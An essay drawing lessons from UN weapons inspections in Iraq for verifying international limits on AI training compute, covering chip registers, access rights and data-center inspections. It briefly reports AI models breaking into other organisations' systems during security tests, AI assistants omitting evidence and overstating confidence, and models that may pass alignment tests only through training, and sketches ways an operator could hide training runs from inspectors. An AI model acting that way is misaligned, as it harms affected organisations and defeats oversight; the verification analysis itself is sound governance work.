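The panel reported that UNSCOM had supervised or certified the destruction, removal or rendering harmless of more than 88,000 filled and unfilled chemical munitions, over 600 tonnes of agent and some 4,000 tonnes of precursor chemicals. A year earlier, UNSCOM had counted only about 38,000 munitions destroyed under its own supervision. Most of the difference is probably because the panel also included munitions that UNSCOM had certified without supervising their destruction. If so, UNSCOM certified more than half of the 88,000 using evidence that inspectors examined afterwards.

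The inspectors also had good reason to keep asking about 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, though the number was small compared with that total. Iraq said it had lost the shells shortly after the Gulf War, and argued that any surviving agent would have decayed too far to matter. UNSCOM tested four intact shells and found that the mustard inside was still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years in harsh conditions. It concluded that such shells could last for decades.

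The panel also listed 500 R-400 aerial bombs, a type that Iraq had developed for chemical agents and later used for biological ones. It suggested that inspectors count the parachute tail sections, since each bomb had one. UNMOVIC was still working on R-400s in 2003. UN News' *Destruction of Iraqi missiles continues under UN supervision* (2003) reported that UNMOVIC biologists had sampled three intact bombs and recovered more fragments at the Al Aziziyah firing range.

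The chemical balance had a deeper weakness because UNSCOM had based it on Iraqi declarations that it had not fully verified. If Iraq understated production by 1,000 shells and then hid those shells, the balance would still show none missing. Iraq could also hide munitions by overstating how many it had used in battle. An Iraqi document on the consumption of chemical munitions in the 1980s disagreed with Iraq's declarations, and if Iraq had fired fewer than it declared, more should have been left over.

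The panel noted that the investigation of these issues might be reaching a "point of impasse", with each further effort producing less. It thought the Council could move on without settling every item, but that the more questions Iraq left open, the more intrusive later monitoring would have to be. This seems better than waiting for a perfect count, because the inspected state earns less intrusive monitoring with each gap it closes.

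### Why counting failed in biology

A government can regrow a biological agent from a seed culture, so even a perfect count would show only what existed on the day inspectors made it. The panel pointed out that producing such agents takes only simple equipment, most of it dual-use, and that Iraq had the knowledge to make them quickly and in large quantities.

UNSCOM still tried to estimate past production, partly from growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. The amount of medium a plant received gives an estimate of the most agent it could have made. But the inspectors found that Iraq had left substantial quantities of medium out of its account. Iraq said it had destroyed the production records, and it relied on recollection and on working backwards from the amount of agent needed to fill its weapons. Working backwards this way is close to circular, because it defines production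 as whatever the weapons required and so can never show any agent left over.

In March 1998, 18 experts from 15 countries spent a week reviewing Iraq's disclosure of its biological weapons program, at a meeting Iraq had requested. Iraq gave them no new information. Based on Iraq's accounting, the experts had no confidence that it had eliminated its weapons, agents, growth media and seed stocks.

The nuclear account was much more complete, although it also lacked some technical documents. The known weapon-usable material was gone, and the IAEA had assembled what the panel called a "technically coherent picture" of the programme. A bomb needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, which nobody can grow from a sample. The IAEA could tolerate some missing documents because Iraq could not quickly turn its remaining knowledge into a weapon without that material or the plants to make it.

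### An illustration with 100,000 chips

AI chips are more like the imported missiles than the bacteria. They are manufactured with serial numbers, and the sellers keep their own records. An inspectorate could compare a state's declaration with those records and then count the chips in the racks.

A 1 per cent error in a chip count looks harmless if it is judged by how long the missing chips would take to perform 10^26 operations. Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100s, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent use. Together they would reach that total in about 29 days. If 1,000 of them were missing and someone had connected them all in a secret building, those chips would need about 2,900 days, or nearly eight years.

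It looks less harmless once training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many AI tests into a single scale of capability. They then estimated how far a model's score rises with more compute, and how far scores rise each year from better methods alone. Their central figures imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. If the owner of the missing chips can use the improved methods, the times shrink as follows:

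| Chips in use | 10^26 operations today | Same capability after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days | under 1 day |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 2,900 days | 480 days | 80 days |

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, depending on which family of models they used to measure the effect of compute. After one year, the 1,000 missing chips might therefore need anywhere from 58 to 2,900 days. An inspectorate could not safely set its permitted error once and never revise it.

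The starting figure of 10^26 may also be too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10^25 instead. The 1,000 missing chips would reach that level in only about 290 days, even without improvement in methods.

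In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had spoken only of "most" of its models, so the strongest might have used more. Nesov also thought the damage depended on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. That is the right question, but nobody can answer it with much confidence before training a model, which is a reason to leave a wide margin.

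Percentages can also mislead because a small share of a large stock can still be many chips. A state with ten million chips that lost track of 1 per cent would have 100,000 unaccounted for, enough for the full run in 29 days. The inspectors would have to limit the number of missing chips, so the permitted percentage would have to fall as the total grew.

Even if every chip is in its rack, inspectors still need to know what the chips have been used for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their compute in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), together with the type of work, the user, the model and the data. As in a material balance, the total that the chips could have supplied should match the total in the log. They argue that strong auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. That might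 be accurate enough to check that companies have moved compute away from research on more capable models, which is the proposal's purpose. It is probably too loose for a ban on large training runs, because 6 per cent of the work of 100,000 chips equals 6,000 chips working full time, which could reach 10^26 operations in about 480 days.

### A register of declared facilities

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025, contains the most detailed plan for such a count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. The treaty would depend on the consent of the United States and China, which would lead it, but the Council could order the same kind of register in a state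 on which it imposed inspections.

The draft covers any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters, gather them into declared facilities and submit a register listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from an international technical body. Private owners could keep their chips, and a large data center could stay where it was if it was monitored.

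One clause would prevent a repeat of Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in the summer of 1991 by barring governments from destroying chips without international oversight. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had arranged a certificate of its destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips by saying they had worn out and been scrapped.

The 120-day period is much more realistic than the 15 days Iraq had, since a government may not know about every cluster that its companies own. It is also long enough for 100,000 chips to complete four runs of 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues consider a staged version in which the largest data centers register within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 chips in the next 30. They worry that staging would give states more opportunities to hide smaller data centers.

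By the draft's own assessment, sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but it is unclear whether investigators could find sites with 1,000, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Enforcing the limit of 16 therefore depends heavily on sales records, informants and honest national authorities. A state that resisted inspection, as Iraq did, would not have honest authorities.

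The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, far below the 10^26 in the illustration. Sixteen H100s, running at lower precision and 50 per cent use, would take about two years to reach that limit. Scher and colleagues accept that better methods would weaken this protection, so their draft also restricts research on AI algorithms.

### Copied weights and know-how

A register of weights would list only the copies that a developer chose to declare. Scher and colleagues do not try to recall models already released openly. They counted between 50 and 100 models trained above their limit by mid-2025, and accepted that people would keep using them. Their draft prohibits further training of such models with more than 10^23 operations. But 16 H100s could perform that many in about 73 days at the rate used in the draft, and a cluster of that size would not have to appear in the register.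 The limit would work against large modifications in big data centers, but much less well against a patient group with a few servers.

Know-how is even harder to account for. After 1991 Iraq kept the core technical teams of its biological programme together, and they kept their knowledge after the fermenters were destroyed. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a government could at least list them, and inspectors could interview them as UNMOVIC hoped to interview the men who had destroyed Iraq's weapons. Such interviews might reveal a secret project, but people who had found a new training method would still know it. At present, 16 chips would need two years to reach the draft's limit. With a method that cut the necessary compute tenfold, they could achieve the same capability in about ten weeks.

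## Access rights and how an inspection was carried out

To check Iraq's declarations, inspectors needed the right to enter sites, read records and question people. Resolution 687 provided for immediate on-site inspection but left most of the practical details open. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar set them out in a letter to Baghdad on 6 May 1991, and Iraq's foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, accepted its terms eleven days later.

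### Where the rights came from

The letter, reprinted in the United Nations legal yearbook for 1991, sets out the inspectors' rights in twelve numbered points. Inspectors could enter and leave Iraq without delay and travel inside the country without advance notice. They could enter any site, above or below ground, copy records, take photographs from the ground or the air, and send samples abroad for analysis. UNSCOM could also designate "any site whatsoever", so Iraq could not keep inspectors out of a building by not declaring it. The inspectors had their own satellite communications and uncensored mail, and they alone controlled their offices, which made it much harder for Iraq to find out where a team was going next.

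The letter gave inspectors the right "to conduct interviews" but did not settle who else could be in the room. It also allowed them to take aerial photographs but gave them no explicit right to fly over the whole country.

After a convoy carrying calutrons escaped inspection in June 1991, Iraq promised a UN delegation that inspectors could stop and search moving vehicles. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 707*, adopted unanimously on 15 August 1991, required Iraq to give inspectors access to vehicles and to all areas, equipment and records. Iraq also had to let inspectors fly planes and helicopters anywhere without interference, and stop moving or destroying anything connected with the forbidden programmes. In a reply circulated by the United Nations, Iraq asked which items it was supposed to have kept from the inspectors, and why the Council had included that demand if there were none.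 On 6 September, Iraq blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters.

In October, the UN Security Council approved the plans for ongoing monitoring in resolution 715 and confirmed that UNSCOM could keep designating new places for inspections and overflights. The inspectors would therefore keep these rights after the weapons were gone. According to the United Nations chronology, the plans also required Iraq to accept whichever inspectors UNSCOM chose.

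Resolution 1441 of November 2002, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, added the last of the inspectors' access rights. UNMOVIC and the IAEA could now interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and could help witnesses and their families leave the country. They could also freeze a site by declaring an exclusion zone, in which Iraq had to suspend ground and air movement so that nothing left before inspectors had finished. This power would have helped an earlier team in July 1992, when Iraq kept the inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks and probably removed material in the meantime.

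All these rights depended on who decided what they covered. If Iraq could have ruled that a staff list was not a weapons document, it could have withheld the list despite the inspectors' right to copy weapons documents. On 24 September 1991 the Council's president repeated that UNSCOM was the sole judge of which documents, sites and materials were subject to inspection. The following February the Council took the same position on which items Iraq had to destroy. An AI mandate would need a similar rule, because a developer could otherwise describe a forbidden training run as a routine test and withhold the records.

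### From New York to the report

UNSCOM planned its no-notice inspections, which it did not announce to Iraq in advance, outside the country. Analysts in New York picked a target by comparing Iraq's declarations with aerial photographs, suppliers' records and information from governments. The Executive Chairman appointed a chief inspector, whose team usually met in Bahrain to train before flying to Iraq. Planning abroad kept Iraqi listening devices from picking up the destination, and often only a few members of the team knew it.

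The May 1991 letter required UNSCOM to identify the site and give Iraq the chief inspector's name and an estimate of the team's size. Iraq then named an official to deal with the team. But the letter set no minimum notice, so inspectors could drive out of Baghdad with their Iraqi escorts behind them and name the site when they reached its gate. Because they could also inspect any number of sites at once, Iraq could not assume that other sites were safe from inspection while one team was busy.

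When they reached a site, the inspectors first tried to stop anything from leaving. Some watched the exits, if possible with a helicopter overhead, while the chief inspector dealt with the Iraqi representative. The others went through the buildings, comparing what they saw with what Iraq had declared. If Iraq had said that a plant made animal feed, for example, they would look for filters or safety equipment that such a plant does not need. They photographed and measured the equipment, took swabs, copied files and questioned the staff.

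Inspectors had to send some samples to laboratories abroad, and Iraq could interfere with their removal. In November 1996 it stopped UNSCOM from taking the remains of missile engines out of the country. It allowed their removal in February 1997, after the Council demanded it.

The chief inspector wrote a report for the Executive Chairman, and analysts used it to decide whether to close a question, ask Iraq for an explanation or plan another visit. The Council received regular reports, and resolution 715 required one on the monitoring plans at least every six months. The Council heard about refusals much sooner. When Iraq turned a team away on 13 June 1996, the Council condemned the refusal the next day. An AI inspectorate would need to report its technical findings just as quickly, because a large training run could begin and end between two half-yearly reports.

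### Four days in a parking lot

The best-known confrontation of 1991 was over documents. In late September an IAEA team led by David Kay, an American, searched offices in Baghdad and found extensive records of Iraq's efforts to get a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials took some of the documents back. The inspectors then found a second set and refused to give it up. Iraq would not let them leave with it, so the team stayed in the parking lot for four days.

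The right to satellite communications let Kay describe the situation to reporters by telephone while Iraqi guards surrounded the team. Iraq objected that the files included personnel records. During this dispute, the Council's president declared UNSCOM the sole judge of what inspectors could examine. On the same day, the president noted a letter that the Council took as Iraq's unconditional acceptance of resolution 707. Iraq was therefore conceding the argument over helicopters while still holding the team. It let the inspectors leave with the documents after the president threatened enforcement.

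The papers were more useful than the offices because a building can have several innocent explanations. Iraq had presented Al-Atheer, a complex south of Baghdad, as a centre for materials research, and much of its equipment could have served that purpose. The documents tied it to the design of a nuclear weapon, and in 1992 the IAEA supervised the destruction of its main buildings. Documents could also lead inspectors to people, suppliers and sites they had never heard of, whereas they usually learned little about other sites from searching a building.

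Records would matter even more at a data center, where the chips look the same whatever they are computing.

### Interviews with an official in the room

Iraqi officials often sat in on interviews. A scientist who contradicted the government's account in front of them risked his job, and possibly his life. The officials could also work out from the questions what the inspectors already knew, and prepare the next witness accordingly. This made even honest answers much less useful, because the inspectors could not tell them from rehearsed ones.

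In August 1996 the Council called Iraq's refusals of access and its attempts to set conditions for interviews a "gross violation" of its obligations. Inspectors gained a clear right to interview people in private only with resolution 1441, and even then it was hard to use. Hans Blix told the Council in January 2003 that UNMOVIC had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad, and that all would speak only at the offices of Iraq's monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present. Some witnesses later agreed to speak alone. In March, Blix still thought it difficult to rule out undue influence on interviews inside Iraq. He planned to request interviews abroad, but the invasion began before any took place.

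Interviews abroad would still have had problems. A witness could refuse to go, and the government could punish any relatives he left behind. If he took them all with him, the government would probably guess that he intended to talk.

### The same steps at a data center

Suppose inspectors arrive unannounced at a data center with 100,000 declared chips. They would have to freeze the site differently from one in Iraq, because the operator could send the evidence out over the network. A model with a trillion weights may take up about 14 terabytes in the middle of training, since the program stores several extra numbers for each weight. Over a link carrying 100 gigabits a second, the operator could transfer all of it in 19 minutes. Inspectors would therefore have to block large outgoing transfers as well as ban deletions. Cutting every connection would be safer, but it could also shut down a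 hospital's software.

Counting the chips is feasible now, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relies on such a count. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of all 100,000. If 1 per cent of the declared chips are missing, the probability that *n* randomly chosen chips are all in place is about 0.99^*n*. This falls below 5 per cent at around 300 chips, which a small team could probably check in a day. The check works only if the operator cannot predict the sample or fill the gaps in time. A clean result would show that few of the declared chips were missing, but not whether there were undeclared chips or how any of the chips had been used.

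Power and job records would help with the second question. If all 100,000 chips were H100s, they would draw up to 70 megawatts, so an operator who claimed that half of them were idle would have trouble explaining a meter reading near that figure. Large training runs can also leave a pattern in the readings, because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. An operator could disguise the pattern by giving the chips dummy work during the pauses.

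Job records, which list what ran on which chips and for whom, are more informative. Dean and Larsen treat auditing these records as practical, but inspectors would need an error rate well below Dean and Larsen's 6 per cent to enforce a limit on training runs.

Inspectors would also have to check that the log was true, which means examining the training code and data. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Inspectors could load one, repeat the declared work up to the next and see whether they got nearly the same weights. The match might not be exact, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Repeating a random 1 per cent of a run would take about 1 per cent of its compute, and could expose an operator who had logged the training of a language model as weather forecasting. This method is less ready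 for use than counting chips, because inspectors would need chips they trusted and would see some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

Even a cooperative company may not know what is in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company identified three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models had done. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, which the company discovered while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

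No inspection team could read that much, so it would have to use AI as well, which carries its own risks. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation by researchers from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research into an attack by about 700 AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators' AI assistants repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and expressed too much confidence. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. An inspectorate would need the right to take the whole archive, as Kay's team insisted on doing with its documents, because the operator's selection may unintentionally leave out the important part.

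Testing the model would show what it can do, which inspectors cannot work out from a count of operations. Outside evaluators already run such tests. But a model's performance depends partly on its harness, the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face that a weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one. A low score might only mean the inspectors had used a poor harness. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one trained at the site, for instance by comparing its weights with the last checkpoint.

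Testing whether a model is safe is even harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. No settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute. Models may do well on alignment tests only because training taught them to. This is a strong objection to a mandate that bans dangerous tendencies, but a weaker one to a limit on chips or operations, which inspectors can at least try to count.

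Engineers could tell inspectors things that the records leave out, such as why a project moved to another site. METR already interviews employees with a company's consent, as it did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Under a compulsory mandate, a company lawyer in the room could have some of the intimidating effect that Iraqi officials had in interviews, although most engineers would be risking a career and perhaps valuable shares, not their lives. Engineers on a secret government project could face danger much closer to that in Iraq. The mandate should therefore override confidentiality agreements and allow private interviews abroad from the first day.

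### What METR could conclude by invitation

METR's work at Anthropic is probably the closest thing yet to an inspection of a leading AI developer, though it depends on the company's consent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, but it did neither.

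Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

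The reviewers could agree with a conclusion while rejecting much of the case for it, and they could correct the impression the public version gave. But they could not confirm from one internal report that it was complete. The experts who reviewed Iraq's biological disclosure in 1998 had a similar limitation. They could see that the account was inadequate, but someone would still have had to check even a coherent account on the ground.

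In October 2026 Anthropic widened METR's access, giving six METR employees workspace, company equipment and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions within agreed categories, and that it decides what falls within them. Iraq had no comparable power over UNSCOM's reports to the Council.

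METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

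This kind of disagreement is useful to know about, but an outsider has to take much of the reasoning on trust. Council members would be less willing to trust that reasoning if sanctions depended on it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what the company may have to keep private for commercial reasons. A Council inspectorate that enforced a limit on training runs would have to report on both.

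### When the computation is somewhere else

Iraq needed specific facilities to make each kind of weapon. It could not move Al-Hakam's fermenters to another town overnight, and a calutron plant needed heavy equipment and a large power supply. When inspectors searched such a site and found nothing, they had ruled out significant weapons work there.

A training run is much less tied to a particular building. The operator can save a checkpoint, stop the job and resume it later on other chips. A developer can also spread one run over several data centers, as Google did with its Gemini Ultra model in 2023. An inspector might find a data hall serving ordinary customers only hours after it was used to train a forbidden model.

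Inspectors may also need access to a site in another country. The May 1991 letter gave UNSCOM freedom of movement "within Iraq", which was enough to reach Iraq's weapons plants. A government under an AI mandate could rent chips abroad through a company with a harmless-sounding name, and its engineers could run the job from an office in their own country. Inspectors who searched that office might find only a few laptops. To follow the work, they would need payment and network records, and access to a data center whose own government had not agreed to inspection.

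Simultaneous visits would help because a chip cannot be in two buildings at once. If inspectors also froze the job records at every declared site at the same hour, they could see whether work had moved between sites. But clean results at nine sites would prove very little if a tenth, undeclared site had enough chips for the whole run. Inspectors in Iraq also had to worry about hidden sites, but a hidden weapons plant needed its own equipment and materials, whereas a secret AI project may need only a connection to someone else's data center.

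## Presidential sites and the protection of secrets

Inspectors had the right to enter any site in Iraq, but it was hardest to use at intelligence headquarters, ministries and the president's compounds. Any government would want to keep inspectors out of such places, which were also good places to hide things. Between 1996 and 1998 Iraq won special rules for these sites, first from UNSCOM and then from the Secretary-General.

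### The 1996 rules for sensitive sites

After Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995, UNSCOM began looking for the organisations that had hidden Iraq's weapons. Its teams tried to enter security buildings and ministries, which led to a series of standoffs. In June 1996 Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who then headed UNSCOM, went to Baghdad and worked out rules with Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz for inspecting any site that Iraq declared "sensitive". According to a declassified U.S. Department of Defense note, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?*, Ekéus believed he had no other way to make Iraq comply.

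The rules let Iraq hold a team at the gate until a senior official arrived, and only four inspectors could then go in. In return, Iraq had to stop all movement inside the site while the other inspectors watched the exits and a helicopter monitored the site from above. Ekéus thought the delay would do no harm if nothing could leave. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, from Britain's Iraq Inquiry, quotes him as saying that every Council member except the United States and Britain welcomed the arrangement. Hans Blix wrote that both the Americans and Iraq thought it limited rights the Council had already granted. The Independent reported that Iraq blocked a team outside Baghdad less than a month after the agreement.

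Only Iraq could enforce the freeze inside the fence, and this was the weak point. On 17 September 1997 a team waited 50 minutes outside a site in central Baghdad for the senior official to arrive. While it waited, according to UNSCOM (1997), the inspectors filmed people moving files, burning documents and emptying cans of ash into a nearby river. UNSCOM considered the inspection worthless and could not know what the documents had contained. That same day, Aziz assured Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus in July, that two similar incidents earlier in the week had been small and unintended.

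A 50-minute wait would be even worse at a data center, since the operator could send a half-trained model out over the network in less than half that time. If the drives are encrypted, the operator could also make their contents unreadable within seconds by erasing the key, without having to burn anything. The inspectors would therefore need their own switch to shut off the outgoing network lines, and a copy of the job records stored off-site before they arrived.

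On 27 September, ten days after the fire, and again on 29 September and 1 October, Iraq went further and stopped teams on the road to three sites, which it called "presidential/residential" and said were closed to inspectors altogether. The chief inspector offered to follow the rules for sensitive sites, but Iraq still refused access.

These refusals were exceptional. In the six months to October 1997, UNSCOM's visiting teams carried out more than 170 site inspections and its resident teams more than 700, most of them without hindrance. But UNSCOM told the Council that it needed access to the sites "which count", and the number of successful visits is little evidence that it had such access.

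### How the closed sites were opened

In December, Aziz told Butler that Iraq recognised five categories of site: normal sites, national security sites, presidential and sovereign sites, civilian sites and private homes, and foreign sites (United Nations, 1997). Under this scheme, inspectors could never enter presidential and sovereign sites.

Butler returned in January and asked how large these sites were. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 22 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) contains his account of the talks. Aziz named eight presidential sites but refused to provide a map, saying that Iraq's enemies could use it to choose targets. Butler suggested special procedures for the buildings where Saddam lived and worked, and the existing rules for the warehouses and other buildings around them. Aziz proposed postponing the whole subject until April. He also asked whether UNSCOM believed that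 Iraq would keep anthrax in the president's residences, and whether Iraq would not have moved it by now if it had. The second question was fair, but a government can move material out of any site if it argues about access for long enough.

The United States and Britain sent more forces to the Gulf, while France and Russia looked for a compromise. In *President Saddam Hussein Meeting Reports with Arab and Foreign Ministers Delegates* (1998), the Wilson Center published the Iraqi minutes of a meeting on 4 February between Saddam and a French envoy. The envoy warned that the Americans were considering a powerful strike. Saddam replied that the Americans wanted to enter the palaces to humiliate Iraq and did not believe weapons were inside.

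The French government defended its approach in *France and the crisis of the presidential sites in Iraq*. It argued that a war over eight sites would be disproportionate when inspections were continuing everywhere else, and that bombing would certainly end Iraq's cooperation but could not destroy weapons whose location nobody knew. Iraq went almost four years without inspectors after the bombing of December 1998, which supports the point about cooperation. France conceded that diplomacy had worked only in combination with military pressure. It hoped the agreement would settle the question of access for good, but the agreement did not.

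Before Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad, he sent a small team to map the presidential sites. Its report, in Annan's *Letter dated 27 February 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998), put their total area at about 31.5 square kilometres. Radwaniyah, near Baghdad, accounted for more than half, and artificial lakes covered about 10 square kilometres. The surveyors found mostly guesthouses and villas behind high walls or fences. Only the Republican Palace site in Baghdad had large office buildings.

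The survey was useful because Iraq could no longer apply the label "presidential" to any site that inspectors were approaching. An AI mandate should also define any restricted areas before the first inspection. Marking the outline of a building would not be enough, because a military computing hall might share storage and network cables with the commercial hall next door. The boundary would have to show which racks and connections belonged to each.

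Annan and Aziz signed a memorandum on 23 February, and Annan's *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998) gives the text. Iraq promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about national security, sovereignty and dignity. At the eight sites, senior diplomats would accompany the experts on "initial and subsequent entries", under a commissioner appointed by Annan. UNSCOM's existing procedures would apply everywhere else. Annan also promised to bring the lifting of sanctions to the Council's full attention, but this did not commit the Council to any action.

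Butler said the memorandum strengthened UNSCOM (United Nations, 1998). The Washington Institute, an American think tank, thought its wording on sovereignty and dignity gave Iraq an excuse to obstruct future inspections. The Council endorsed the memorandum on 2 March in resolution 1154 and threatened Iraq with the "severest consequences" for any violation (Congressional Research Service).

The memorandum did not specify what would happen if unrestricted access and Iraqi dignity conflicted, but the detailed procedures in Annan's *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998) did, and they favoured the inspectors. The heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA would decide whether and when to enter a presidential site. At least two diplomats had to go with each team, but only as observers. The team had to consider any Iraqi comment about entering a particular building, but made the decision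 itself. The procedures set no minimum notice, so they formally still allowed surprise visits.

### A thousand buildings in eight days

The first results were good. In the second week of March, UNSCOM inspected several sensitive sites at short notice and entered the Ministry of Defence for the first time (Leklem 1998, *UNSCOM Completes First Inspections at 'Presidential Sites'*).

The visits to the presidential sites ran from 26 March to 2 April. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan UN official, was the commissioner, accompanied by 20 senior diplomats from 20 countries. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, led about 71 inspectors from 17 countries, and 14 IAEA experts took part. Annan's *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998) contains Dhanapala's and Duelfer's reports.

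The inspectors went into about 1,000 buildings in eight days. Each of the three entry teams averaged some 40 buildings a day and could spend only a few minutes in most of them. Duelfer described the mission as a baseline survey to record where the buildings were and what they were for. He also wanted to establish that inspectors could use their normal methods at these sites, including spot checks of documents and computers.

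The inspectors did not conduct a search, and they found nothing forbidden. Iraq had had more than a month to prepare. Outside Baghdad, the inspectors found no documents or computers, and most buildings were largely empty. Iraq had even cleared the part of the Republican Palace that it described as the president's. Iraq said it had expected to be bombed, which is plausible given the forces in the Gulf. Whatever the reason, the inspectors could learn little except about the buildings themselves. They could judge whether a hall was suitable for making or storing weapons, but they could not tell what had been in it in January.

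The most serious quarrel was over photographs from the UNSCOM helicopter. Iraq at first refused to allow them, citing national security, and Duelfer would not go on with the inspection without them. Iraqi officials would not discuss it with him and appealed to Annan's representatives, then to Annan himself. Annan supported Duelfer, and Iraq gave way. In Baghdad the Iraqis objected again, asking why UNSCOM needed a helicopter when it had pictures from the American U-2 aircraft that flew for it. They agreed to a flight only on condition that it set no precedent.

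Iraq also objected to satellite positioning (GPS) equipment, although Annan's surveyors had used it at the same sites in February. At Radwaniyah the two sides reached a compromise that covered only the initial visits to the presidential sites. A few days later, GPS readings settled disagreements over the boundaries of both Baghdad sites. Iraq raised security objections to sketching buildings and examining computers as well, but it allowed spot checks of the few computers still there.

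Some difficulties were more mundane. Iraqi escorts often outnumbered inspectors by five to one, and convoys sometimes stretched for more than a kilometre. When nobody could find a key, Iraqi officials were often willing to break down the door, even a steel one. Nobody can force open an encrypted server that way, so an AI mandate would have to require each operator to keep someone on call who can unlock the records.

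### Whether the inspectors could come back

Duelfer and Lieutenant-General Amer Rashid, Iraq's oil minister, redrew the boundaries of four sites and signed a note on the result. Duelfer wanted the note to require 24 hours' notice of any future change. Rashid refused because such a clause would imply that UNSCOM had a continuing right to enter. In his view, Iraq had agreed only to a series of visits over a limited period. Duelfer left the clause out and warned the Council that this only postponed the question.

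Annan disagreed with Rashid. At a press conference on 16 April, he said the agreement allowed inspectors "to go back again" and was not for one time only (Aita, 1998, *Annan*). He said he had spent more time on this point with Saddam than on any other. Yet the memorandum referred only to "initial and subsequent entries", which Iraq could read as allowing only one more round of visits after the first. The question was still open when UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998. The Council settled it in resolution 1441 of 2002, which gave inspectors the same access to presidential sites as to any others.

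The memorandum could have prevented this dispute by stating how long access would last, though Iraq might not have signed it then. Negotiators of an AI inspection agreement will also be tempted to leave the duration vague. They should specify it, because developers can refill an empty data hall with chips after the last agreed visit.

### Dhanapala, Duelfer and Iraq's reply

Dhanapala and Duelfer agreed on most of the facts, and both considered Iraq's cooperation good enough to complete the visits. But Dhanapala wrote mainly about how people had behaved. He found relations between the inspectors and the Iraqis correct and professional, and credited the diplomats with clearing up several misunderstandings. He noted that it was unclear whether the working arrangements would apply to later visits, but he did not mention that the buildings were empty or that Rashid had claimed access was temporary.

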